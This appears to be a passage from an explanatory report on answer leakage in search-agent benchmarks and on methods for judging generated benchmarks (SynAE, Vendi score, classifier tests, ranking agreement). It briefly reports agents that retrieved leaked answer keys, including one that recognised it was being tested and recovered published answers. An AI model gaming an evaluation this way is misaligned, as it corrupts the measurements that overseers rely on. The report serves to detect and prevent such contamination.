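Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name. The contamination rate was about 3.4% on HLE for all three agents, about 1% on SimpleQA, and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. They summarise these rates as approximately 3%, which fits HLE best. In one session, an agent worked out a wrong answer to an HLE question, found the stored answer in a copy of the benchmark that another user had uploaded, and gave that answer instead.

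On HLE, one agent's accuracy was over 10 percentage points higher on the contaminated questions than on the others, and another's was 20 points higher. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, the copies raised the agents' HLE scores by roughly 0.034 × 15 = 0.5 points. On GPQA, the agents were no more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the rest, probably because the models could answer most GPQA questions without searching.

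The address check misses copies on sites other than Hugging Face, and it counts any Hugging Face address that contains "hle", even in a word like "athlete". To look for leaks elsewhere, Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, which cannot be copies of it. The agents scored lower on HLE and SimpleQA than with unrestricted search, so newer pages had helped. Some of those pages may have contained leaked answers, and others may just have been useful. The date filter can also miss pages that lack a recorded date.

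The 3% figure also applies only to Perplexity's agents in mid-2025. Han and colleagues tested search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well, but these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that those companies' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, better tools could increase contamination.

### Three types of leak in medical tests

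Wang and colleagues looked for leaks across the whole web by running Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. They could read the agent's full trajectories, and they checked each turn for three types of leak. In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include a URL for the benchmark or for a site likely to host it. In question-context leakage, a page contains the question's wording or its source passage but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, a page contains both the question and the answer.

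They detected the first type by comparing web addresses with a list of patterns. The list contains hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, flashcard sites, the benchmarks' names, and the words "quiz", "question" and "test". "Test" is a poor sign of contamination in medicine, since the address of a page about a blood test could match it.

For the second type, a program finds the longest run of characters that a page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's length. This detects copied wording but doesn't show whether the page also contains the answer. For the third type, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the retrieved text and flags a leak only if the text explicitly pairs a long verbatim part of the question with the right answer. A similar case with a patient of a different age doesn't count, and neither does a clinical guideline from which a reader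 could deduce the answer.

To check the model's judgements, people labelled the first 160 questions of Medbullets, a set of practice questions for US medical exams. Every leak the model flagged in them was real (100% precision), and it found 83.3% of the real leaks (recall). But it flagged only ten turns in the full set of 298 questions, so the recall figure is based on at most twelve leaks. On MedQA, about 95% of the flagged leaks were real, and the researchers did not measure recall.

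The table below combines their counts for all questions with an explicit answer leak. The last column is the agent's overall accuracy minus its accuracy on the questions without such a leak.

| Benchmark | Questions | With a leaked answer | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 94.9% | 84.7% | 2.5 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 97.6% | 94.4% | 0.2 |
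| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 88.9% | 75.8% | 0.4 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 97.1% | 91.1% | 0.2 |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 100% | 23.3% | 1.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 73.9% | 40.3% | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates performance on the HLE questions by up to 4%. This seems to be the gap between the agent's overall HLE score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions with no suspicious web address. If so, the 4% figure counts every suspicious address as having helped the agent. The detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149 HLE questions, so those three could have added at most two points. Wang and colleagues also write that accuracy exceeds 95% once the answer has leaked, regardless of difficulty, but on MedXpertQA the agent got only 17 of 23 such questions right.

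The differences in the table could understate the effect of the leaks, because they were calculated as if the leaked questions were as hard as the others. Agents search for longer when they struggle with a question, which gives them more chances to find a copy of the test. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions where a suspicious address had appeared than on the rest, as one would expect if those questions were harder. Without searching, it answered 72.5% of the whole MedMCQA set correctly. If it would have done no better than that on the leaked questions without the copies, the leaks added more than five points. Running the leaked questions again with the copies blocked, as Han and colleagues did, would give a better estimate.

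Finding the question without its answer did not reliably help. On the 115 MedMCQA questions where this happened, accuracy was only 61.7%.

### How quickly a leaked answer takes effect

Wang and colleagues also measured how soon the agent reached the right answer after a leak, using a statistic from medical research called a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that an agent that hasn't yet reached the right answer will reach it on the next turn. If that chance is 10% without a leak and 22% after one, the hazard ratio is 22 ÷ 10 = 2.2. A ratio of 1 would mean the leak made no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean the agent reached the right answer more slowly after a leak.

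For explicit answer leaks, the ratios ranged from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on HLE, but both figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Medbullets is 0.99 to 4.86, which just includes no effect. The HLE figure comes from five turns on three questions, and its interval is 2.5 to 32. MedMCQA had far more leaks, and its ratio of 2.3 has a narrower interval of 2.0 to 2.5.

A hazard ratio measures speed, so a high one doesn't necessarily mean a large change in the final score. If agents had a 10% chance of reaching the right answer on each turn, 65% would have reached it after ten turns and 96% after thirty. With a 22% chance, the figures would be 92% and almost 100%. A leak therefore makes the most difference when the agent has few turns left or would never have found the answer without it.

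The ratio for suspicious addresses was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks, which is consistent with agents coming across such addresses on questions they find hard. On four benchmarks, an agent that found the question without the answer was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer on a later turn.

The agent's tentative answers also became more accurate after a leak. On MedMCQA, accuracy rose from 19% on the turn when the answer leaked to 79% on the next turn. The 19% is artificially low because a turn with no tentative answer counted as wrong. The 79% could have been higher, but websites sometimes list the options in a different order, and the agent copied the wrong letter before correcting itself.

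### Why exposure is not the same as inflation

Google's Gemini Deep Research found leaked answers much more often than Tongyi did. For 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, it visited pages with both the question and the answer. Even if leaks caused its whole gain from web search, they raised its score only from 97% to 99%, because the model could already answer almost every question without searching.

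The effect of leaks on a score depends on how many questions leak and how much the agent gains from each one:

inflation = leaked share × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it)

If 3% of the questions leak and the agent's accuracy on them rises from 40% to 95%, the leak inflates the overall score by 0.03 × 55 = 1.65 percentage points. A small leak on a hard test can therefore inflate the score nearly as much as Gemini's 60% exposure on an easy one. Generated benchmarks are particularly at risk if their developers kept only the questions that a solver failed, because agents tend to score low on such questions and so gain more from each leaked answer.

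An inflation of 1.65 points matters more if it affects some agents more than others, and agents with different search tools find different pages. On the same 100 MedQA questions, Step Deep Research found leaked answers for 9% and Valyu found none. Some gaps between leading models are also small. Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on HLE.

### Anthropic's correction to a BrowseComp score

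On 6 March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp results in its *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6. An improved detector had flagged 11 of the 1,266 questions because a group of cooperating agents had reached the answers in an unintended way. The company blocked the pages that leaked the answers and ran the 11 questions again. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

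The formula gives the same result. The leaked share was 11 ÷ 1,266 = 0.87%, and accuracy on those questions was 100% with the leaks and 73% without them, so the inflation was 0.87% × 27% = 0.24 points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points. It did use that rule for a single agent. The detector flagged three of that agent's answers, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. That drop is also 0.24 points, but only by coincidence.

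The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* that on two of the questions, the model recognised the test and recovered its published answers. Developers therefore can't assume that leaks happen only by accident.

Agents can also find traces of earlier agents' searches. Some commercial websites automatically turn each search query into a permanent public page. When an agent searches such a site for part of a benchmark question, a later agent may find the resulting page. These pages seldom contain the answer, but they can show how earlier agents divided up the question or which candidates they considered. The pages also accumulate, so each test on the live web can slightly change what agents can find in the next one.

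### Blocklists, gated access and private questions

A blocklist stops an agent from opening certain web addresses. It takes little effort and works well against known copies of the test, but developers have to keep finding new ones. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of what Han and colleagues' agents gained from searching, and the researchers suspect that other sites held leaks too. Blocking a whole site because it hosts a copy of the test may also cut agents off from other pages they legitimately need.

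HLE and GPQA are gated on Hugging Face, which means that people have to register or accept conditions before they can download them. The leaks that Han and colleagues found came from people who had downloaded the data and uploaded it again without the gate. Some had also removed the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps model developers recognise a benchmark and exclude it from their training data. Han and colleagues asked for several copies to be removed or gated, but this helps only until someone uploads another.

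A private test set keeps the questions and answers off the web. Wang and colleagues recommend private or newly generated questions, though they did not test whether these prevent leaks. Developers can generate a private set with fairly little effort. For example, a developer using a generator like Era by Eon could publish one fictional company as an example and test agents on another made from a secret random seed.

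Keeping an answer key secret prevents outsiders from checking it. Zhao and colleagues could look for errors in BrowseComp-Plus only because it is public. A test on the live web also cannot keep its questions fully private, because the agent sends parts of each one to a search company and perhaps to websites that publish queries.

### Auditing trajectories

Auditors can look for leaks after the test by reading what each agent retrieved. Han and colleagues suggest searching the trajectories for the exact text of the questions, then having models and people review suspicious cases. This can catch copies that a blocklist missed, but it requires complete trajectories. Commercial research agents often return only a summary and a list of web addresses, so Wang and colleagues had to match each question with the pages Gemini had visited and check the matches by hand.

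Anthropic combines audits with blocklists. For HLE, its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a blocklist that covers both searching and opening pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed all the transcripts, and people checked the ones it flagged. Anthropic then marked the confirmed cases as wrong. A later version of this detector found three more cases, which lowered the model's HLE score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

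Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes much the same process with Claude Opus 5 as the reviewer. It adds a rule that the agent can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as search results or links on pages it has read. Anthropic introduced this rule for security, but it also prevents an agent from going straight to a benchmark's data file at an address it remembers.

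The card prints the full blocklist, which is broad. Besides pages about HLE and part of the shopping site AliExpress, it includes web archives, a translation service and code-search sites, presumably because these can display copies of blocked pages. Other developers can reuse the list, but they can't tell how much difference it made, because the card's account of the test doesn't give the number of answers that Anthropic marked wrong.

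Marking every confirmed leaked answer wrong is simple, but it assumes the agent would have failed without the leak. In the BrowseComp correction, the agent answered eight of the 11 affected questions correctly on a second attempt. Rerunning the question with the leak blocked is fairer, though it costs more and the agent may find another copy. A developer could report both scores, since marking every leaked answer wrong gives a lower limit.

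### BrowseComp-Plus and its fixed corpus

A fixed corpus limits the agent to a frozen set of documents instead of the live web, so nobody can add a leaked answer after the developers have checked the documents. The corpus also gives every agent the same pages, which was the main reason Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus.

The 1,266 BrowseComp questions came with answers but no supporting pages. OpenAI's o3 received each question with its answer and searched for pages that supported each clue. It found no usable evidence for 124 questions, and for another 137, at least one of the pages could not be downloaded. Fourteen students then checked the remaining 1,005. They marked the passages that supported each clue, and if something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This left 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents each.

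A corpus of only supporting documents would make searching too easy, so Chen and colleagues added distracting ones. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler questions and collected up to 100 Google results for each of these. The corpus has about 76 distracting documents per original question.

The table shows the percentage of questions that models from mid-2025 answered correctly without searching, with BM25 (which matches by keyword), and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B (which matches by meaning).

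| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| SearchR1-32B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.4 |

The choice of search engine can even change the ranking of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 with BM25 but lost to both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. On the live web, a developer who saw such a reversal could not tell whether the model, the search engine or the pages had caused it. A fixed corpus does not prevent a model from giving answers it already knows, as the first column shows.

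When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. People reviewed the ones it got wrong and found that the documents contained the answers. The corpus is therefore complete enough to test agents fairly, and most of GPT-4.1's failures in the table came from not finding the right documents. The test's settings also added difficulty, because agents saw only the start of each of the top five results. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

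A fixed corpus must be free of pages that quote the benchmark's questions and answers when the developers freeze it. Chen and colleagues collected their pages from the live web after BrowseComp's release, so such a page could have got in. But searching 100,000 documents once for the text of 830 questions is much easier than auditing every session on the live web. Publishing the corpus also puts another copy of the benchmark online, where agents being tested on the original BrowseComp might find it.

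### What a test loses without the live web

The move to a fixed corpus removed about a third of the BrowseComp questions. The questions most likely to remain were those whose evidence o3 could find and a program could download. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that o3's choice of pages may have biased the corpus, and that the corpus omits much of what makes the real web difficult, such as interactive pages, videos and PDFs that a program can't read.

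A score on a fixed corpus is also a poor estimate of how an agent would do on the live web. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google search, between its results with the two search engines in the table. A collection of 100,000 documents has far fewer misleading pages than the web, but an agent confined to it can't use a page the developers overlooked. The corpus can't test whether an agent finds recent information unless the developers keep adding documents, and each new version then needs another check for leaks.

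A benchmark about a fictional company loses nothing by keeping agents off the web, because the generated records are the only source of the answers. An agent that can search only those records cannot find the answer key, even if the developers have published it. If the agent also has web access, as an office assistant might, the developers have to block copies of the benchmark or generate a new company for the test.

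## Measuring how close a generated benchmark is to real data

A benchmark about a fictional company can keep its agents away from leaked answers, but its records and questions may still be unlike real ones. A developer who has some real data can measure the difference. *SynAE* (Wang et al., May 2026) describes a way to do this for agents that use tools. The method takes a real and a synthetic set of trajectories. Each trajectory contains a user's instructions and the agent's replies, tool calls and final output. The method measures the validity, fidelity and diversity of the synthetic set, and only the fidelity measures need the real data.

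### Validity and distances between distributions

The validity rate is the share of synthetic items whose stored tool calls or final output accomplish the user's instruction:

validity rate = valid items ÷ all items

By default, a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, decides which items are valid, though developers can use exact rules instead. On 100 items, its agreement with human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is enough to identify a batch with many broken items, but not to certify individual answers.

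Attribute match compares how often each value of some property, such as a city or a type of question, occurs in the two sets. For categories, it uses the total variation distance:

total variation = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Each *p* is a category's share of the real set, and each *q* is its share of the synthetic set. Suppose the real questions have roughly the mix that GPT-5 nano found in the agent search logs (89% fact-seeking, 4% how-to and 7% reasoning), and a generated benchmark has 30%, 10% and 60%. The differences are 59, 6 and 53 percentage points, which add up to 118, and half of that gives a distance of 0.59. This means 59% of the benchmark's questions would have to change type to match the real mix. A distance of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 1 means they have no category in common.

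For numeric attributes, such as the length of a request, attribute match uses the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two sets of the same size, this is the square root of the average squared difference between values paired in order of size. If three real requests have 5, 7 and 9 words and three generated ones have 13, 15 and 17, every pair differs by eight, so the distance is eight words. The distance has no upper limit, so a developer has to rescale it before averaging it with other measures.

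Any distance needs a baseline, because two random samples from the same source also differ a little. Kucia and Gawlik compared the subjects of generated and student questions for their university chatbot using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 bits for identical mixes to 1 bit for mixes with no overlap. The divergence was 0.203 bits. For a baseline, they drew 1,000 random samples of 165 questions from the generated set, which typically differed from the full set by only 0.016 bits. The difference between generated and student questions was therefore much larger than sampling error would produce.

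### Nearest neighbours and sequences of tool calls

Two sets can have the same mix of categories but contain very different requests. To compare the content, SynAE turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then calculates two shares:

precision = synthetic items close to a real item ÷ all synthetic items

recall = real items close to a synthetic item ÷ all real items

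SynAE counts two items as close if the distance between them is smaller than the usual distance from an item to its *k*-th nearest neighbour within one set. If the lift firm's generator produced only convincing door-sensor tickets, its precision would be high, but its recall would be low because no generated ticket would resemble the firm's real motor-repair tickets.

Other measures compare how agents use their tools. Tool usage match is the total variation distance between the shares of calls that go to each tool. Another measure compares the number of calls per item. The planning distance compares which tool comes next:

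planning distance = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each *d* is the total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions of what follows a particular call or sequence of calls. Each *w* reflects how often that call or sequence occurs in the real data. Suppose that after a search, real agents open a page 70% of the time and search again 30% of the time, while in the synthetic trajectories these figures are 40% and 60%. The distance for searches is then 0.3. If searches carry two-thirds of the weight and the two sets match after every other call, the planning distance is ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.2.

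### Differences in difficulty and ranking

SynAE also runs agents on both the real and the synthetic tasks. The task difficulty difference is the absolute difference between an agent's success rates on the two sets, averaged over all agents. Ranking agreement is the Spearman correlation between the agents' rankings on the two sets, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

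Wang and colleagues give an example with three agents and T1, a set of conversations in which users ask for tourist attractions. An Nvidia Nemotron model generated two synthetic versions of T1, one at a low temperature and one at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random.

| Agent | Real tasks | Synthetic, temperature 0.1 | Synthetic, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
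| 2 | 63.6% | 56.4% | 32.0% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 29.7% |

At temperature 0.1, the agents' success rates differ from the real ones by 0, 7 and 32 percentage points. The difficulty difference is therefore about 13 points, or 0.13, and the order of the agents is unchanged. At temperature 0.5, the difficulty difference more than doubles. Agents 2 and 3 also swap places, which lowers the ranking correlation to 0.5.

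### The Vendi score

SynAE's main measure of diversity comes from *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022). The score estimates how many completely different items would be as diverse as a given set of data. It is based on the effective number of species in ecology, which is lower than the actual count if a few species dominate.

The calculation starts with a table of similarities between every pair of items, usually from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing every entry by the number of items, *n*, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without changing its direction. The score is:

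Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + … + λₙ log λₙ))

Suppose a benchmark has four questions. A and B are identical, C and D are identical, and the two pairs have nothing in common.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the matrix by four turns every 1 into ¼. Multiplying the result by the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (½, ½, 0, 0), so one eigenvalue is ½. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) gives a second eigenvalue of ½. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and none can be negative, so the other two are 0 and add nothing to the sum in the formula. That sum is ½ log ½ + ½ log ½ = −log 2, so the score is exp(log 2) = 2, which means the four questions are as diverse as two completely different ones. The score for four questions can range from 1, if they are identical, to 4, if they are unrelated.

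The score doesn't use real data, so it can't show whether the items are realistic. Random nonsense can be very diverse, and Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality. The score also depends on how the developer defines similarity. SynAE uses embeddings for text, and for tool calls it counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of calls into another. SynAE also offers a simpler measure, attribute diversity, which is highest when every combination of chosen attributes, such as city and type of attraction, is equally common.

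Large benchmarks may need a faster method. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the time needed to find the eigenvalues generally grows with the cube of the number of items, so ten times as many questions take about a thousand times as long.

### What happens when the data are damaged on purpose

Wang and colleagues tested these measures by damaging data in known ways. They took their real data from three published benchmarks: 225 conversations from T1, 200 multi-step requests from BFCL (which covers tasks such as managing files and booking travel), and 260 yes/no planning questions from ACP.

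In the masking test, parts of each request were hidden and a language model filled in the blanks. In the duplication test, copies of a single task replaced part of the set. In the few-example test, a model wrote new requests after seeing between zero and five real ones, which were either kept the same throughout or changed at random. The table gives some results for T1. Precision and recall are for the final outputs, and the Vendi score is for the conversations.

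| Synthetic set | Precision | Recall | Vendi score | Difficulty difference | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90% masked | 0.24 | 0.69 | 25.0 | 0.160 | 1.0 |
| 90% copies of one task | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.5 | 0.165 | 0.5 |
| No examples | 0.04 | 0.16 | 21.8 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| Five fixed examples | 0.37 | 0.52 | 9.1 | 0.124 | 0.5 |
| Five random examples | 0.47 | 0.71 | 10.4 | 0.138 | 1.0 |

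With 90% masking, the data became less faithful but the Vendi score more than doubled. Wang and colleagues conclude that masking increases diversity, but their measure of attribute diversity fell from 4.26 to 2.55. The wording had become more varied, but the cities and types of attraction had become less varied, which the Vendi score alone would not show.

Duplication lowered the Vendi score sharply but hardly affected precision, since a copy of a real task is still close to a real task. Recall can also stay high despite duplication. On BFCL, it was still 0.95 when 90% of the set consisted of copies, and fell to 0.005 only when every item was the same. This is probably because the few distinct tasks left were far apart, which widened the distance that counted as close.

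The few-example test most resembles what developers do when they expand a small amount of seed data. Changing the examples also helped on BFCL, where recall with five examples rose from 0.33 to 0.72. But similar success rates don't show that generated tasks are similar to real ones. With no examples, the T1 tasks had almost the same difficulty as the real ones, even though only 4% of their outputs were close to a real output.

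In a fourth test, Wang and colleagues deliberately broke some items by swapping in tool inputs or final outputs that did not fit the request. On T1, the validity rate fell almost one point for every point of added errors. Because these errors were obvious, the test doesn't show that the judge would notice a subtler fault, such as the second valid answer to the lift question.

Some measures gave poor scores even on undamaged data. With nothing masked, BFCL had a difficulty difference of 0.146, although every other distance was zero. A set containing only copies of one BFCL task had a smaller difference, 0.108. On ACP, the ranking correlation with nothing masked was only 0.5. Developers should therefore first run the same comparison on two sets of real data to learn how much the results vary when nothing is wrong.

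### A case study in repairing a skewed set

Wang and colleagues also simulated a developer using SynAE to improve a data set. They removed most of the T1 conversations about four types of attraction, including sport and culture, then tried to restore the balance. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1. The original T1 data scored 0.72 for diversity.

| Data | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
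|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Relabelled | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Generated with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Generated with Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Generated with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Relabelling replaced one type of attraction with another in the user's request. It used few resources and raised diversity, but validity fell to 0.82 because the rest of the conversation no longer fitted. For example, a user might ask for sporting attractions and the assistant would still offer a choice between museums and concerts. Writing new conversations with a small model fixed this but made the data less faithful. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, did well on diversity, validity and faithfulness.

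The skewed data's perfect fidelity suggests that the comparison used the skewed set itself as the real data. If so, restoring the missing attractions, as the developer wanted, would lower fidelity somewhat. The average scores also don't show which measure changed, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best way to combine such different measures.

### How far SynAE applies to search agents

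The case for using SynAE on search benchmarks is still weak. The "real" data in its experiments are benchmarks, not records of what users asked, so a high fidelity score means only that a synthetic set resembles another benchmark.

Its tool measures are also designed for agents that choose among many named functions, whereas a search agent mostly alternates between searching and opening pages. Two sets of search trajectories could have identical tool usage even if one set's queries used exact names and the other's used vague descriptions. A developer could compare embeddings of the queries instead, but Wang and colleagues did not test this on open web search, and they leave interactive environments to future work.

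The ranking results come from only three agents, based on models with about one, four and eight billion parameters. With three agents and no ties, the Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Three of the six possible orders score at least 0.5, so a random order would do so half the time. The stronger models may also keep their lead on almost any test, which is Wang and colleagues' explanation for why the ranking held under heavy masking.

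SynAE is still useful for finding faults before testing more agents. Its model calls would cost less than $5 per data set with GPT-5.4-mini, and most of its measures of requests and answers don't depend on the type of tool.

### Training a classifier to tell real from generated

Instead of choosing which properties to compare, a developer can train a classifier to look for any difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

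1. Combine equal numbers of real and generated items and label each one.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure how often it labels the test items correctly.
5. Compare this accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the generated and real sets come from the same distribution, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart varies around 50% with a standard error of √(1 ÷ 4n), where *n* is the number of test items. With 100 test items, the standard error is five percentage points, so an accuracy above about 58% would occur by chance one time in 20. With 10,000, the threshold is about 50.8%, so the test can detect even a trivial difference. Small tests can miss serious differences. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 60% has about a 64% chance of detecting the difference with 100 test items, and a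 22% chance with 20.

A generated set passes if the classifier can't distinguish it from the real one, but a better classifier might. In *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, Zhang (2026) shuffled each column of four real tables separately, which destroyed every relationship between columns. A linear classifier, which adds up the evidence from each column, could barely distinguish the shuffled rows from real ones. The shuffled tables scored between 0.978 and 0.998 on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. Boosted trees, which can use combinations of values, separated them almost perfectly, scoring between 0.956 and 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is complete separation. Zhang credits earlier studies with discovering this weakness of linear classifiers.

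The shuffled shipping directory, for example, would still have the right number of shipping firms and the right number of companies in the port, so a linear classifier could fail to distinguish it from the real one. For this reason, Gruenbaum and colleagues use boosted trees in their own shuffling test, where the classifier is supposed to tell shuffled data from the original.

Even if a strong classifier can't tell a generated benchmark from real data, the stored answers may be wrong. The classifier may be given only the records, and a realistic question can still have a wrong stored answer.

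A failure doesn't show that the difference affects agents' scores. If every generated ticket ended with a full stop and half of the real ones did not, a classifier could use that to tell them apart, but agents might perform equally well on both. Zhang found that destroying all relationships between columns badly harmed models trained on the data, but that the smaller faults of two modern generators did not predict how well models trained on their output would do. After a failure, the developer should find out what the classifier relied on. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest examining its most important features and the items it labelled most confidently.

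### Comparing model rankings

Developers often care most about whether a generated benchmark would lead them to choose the same agent as a real one would. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, call this check benchmark agreement testing. The developer runs the same models on a new benchmark and a trusted one, then measures how closely the results agree. A later account of this work, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, covers more than 40 benchmarks and warns that the method has no standard procedure and that often overlooked choices can change the result.

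The number of models is one such choice. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites Perlitz and colleagues' advice to use at least ten models with a range of abilities. It also puts the standard error of a rank correlation across 15 models at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. The usual approximation, 1 ÷ √(n − 1), gives 0.33 for ten models and 0.71 for three.

*Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* reports a larger test, with 31 search systems. It compares the systems' rankings on real and generated queries using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Tau was 0.82 when people judged the results, which means about 91% of the pairs were in the same order. It was 0.86 when GPT-4 judged the results for the generated queries.

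This good result depended on people selecting the queries and on fully marking which passages were relevant. Experts kept only 31 of the 97 generated queries, removing those that seemed unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. Tau fell to 0.16 when only the passage used to write each query counted as relevant. A developer who accepts only that source page as correct could therefore get a badly wrong ranking, even with the same queries.

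A high overall correlation can also hide disagreement about the best systems. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found that system rankings based on models' relevance judgements agreed well overall with those based on human judgements. Agreement was much lower on measures that give more weight to the top of the list, which is the part that matters when the ranking is used to choose the best agent.

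Agreement also doesn't show that two tests measure the same ability, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. In *benchmark correlations*, the AI research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. *Benchmark^2* (2026) treats an average tau above 0.7 with other benchmarks in the same field as high, but Epoch AI's figures aren't directly comparable with that threshold because Spearman correlations are usually higher than tau. They do show that a generated search test could agree fairly well with a human-made one just because both favour stronger models. A developer should check that the generated test agrees more closely with a search test than with, say, a mathematics test.

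The scoring method can also change the result. When van Elburg and colleagues varied how their systems retrieved passages, the average tau between system rankings on generated and human-written questions was 0.84 with a measure of word overlap, but 0.08 with a measure of whether relevant passages appeared near the top of the results. Each ranking had only four systems, so the team did not test for statistical significance.

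Two tests can also rank models in the same order while giving different scores. Rahmani and colleagues estimate that, with human judges, search systems scored 0.059 higher (on a ranking measure from 0 to 1) on queries written by GPT-4 than on other queries. If every system gains about the same amount, their order stays the same, but the scores overstate how well the systems would serve users.

The rankings can disagree even when the generated test is sound. The human-made test may contain questions that some models have memorised, or two models may be so close that chance decides their order. Having people attempt both tests can help, because a model's training data doesn't affect their scores. *LiveBrowseComp* did this with annotators who had not written any of the questions and who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

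### When there are no real data

A developer without real data can still compare a generated set with published statistics, as Gruenbaum and colleagues do with their realism scorecard, but the comparison is only as reliable as the statistics. A company that can't release its records may be able to release totals. The lift firm, for instance, could report how many of its repairs involved door sensors and how long they took without sharing another ticket. Those totals would show whether six in ten is a realistic share. The firm would also need to release totals for combinations of fields to show whether the same buildings keep having the same faults.

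Experts can review individual items for wrong answers and unnatural requests. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports a human review of 80 randomly chosen items from a generated benchmark. Three had wrong answers and three had no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%. A model acting as judge flagged only three of these six items, along with two others that the reviewers had not.

Reviewing a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If a review finds six faults in 80 items, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%. If the true rate were 5%, an expert who checked 60 items would still find no faults about one time in 20. Experts who read items one by one are also unlikely to notice that the mix of items is wrong or that the questions are too easy for models.

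Collecting a small real sample is usually better, even before a product has users. Kucia and Gawlik recommend 50 to 100 real questions. These can come from intended users or people standing in for them. A developer can compare the questions' length and subjects with those of the generated set without having any answers.

A random sample of 50 questions is enough to reveal large differences. Class schedules made up 27% of the students' questions in Warsaw, nearly 19 percentage points more than in the generated set. The standard error of that share in a sample of 50 is about six points, so the difference would probably stand out. The sample would also have about a 98% chance of including a question about the academic calendar, a topic that made up 7.5% of students' questions. But it would have a 61% chance of missing a type that makes up 1% of requests, and it could not reliably rank agents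 with similar scores.

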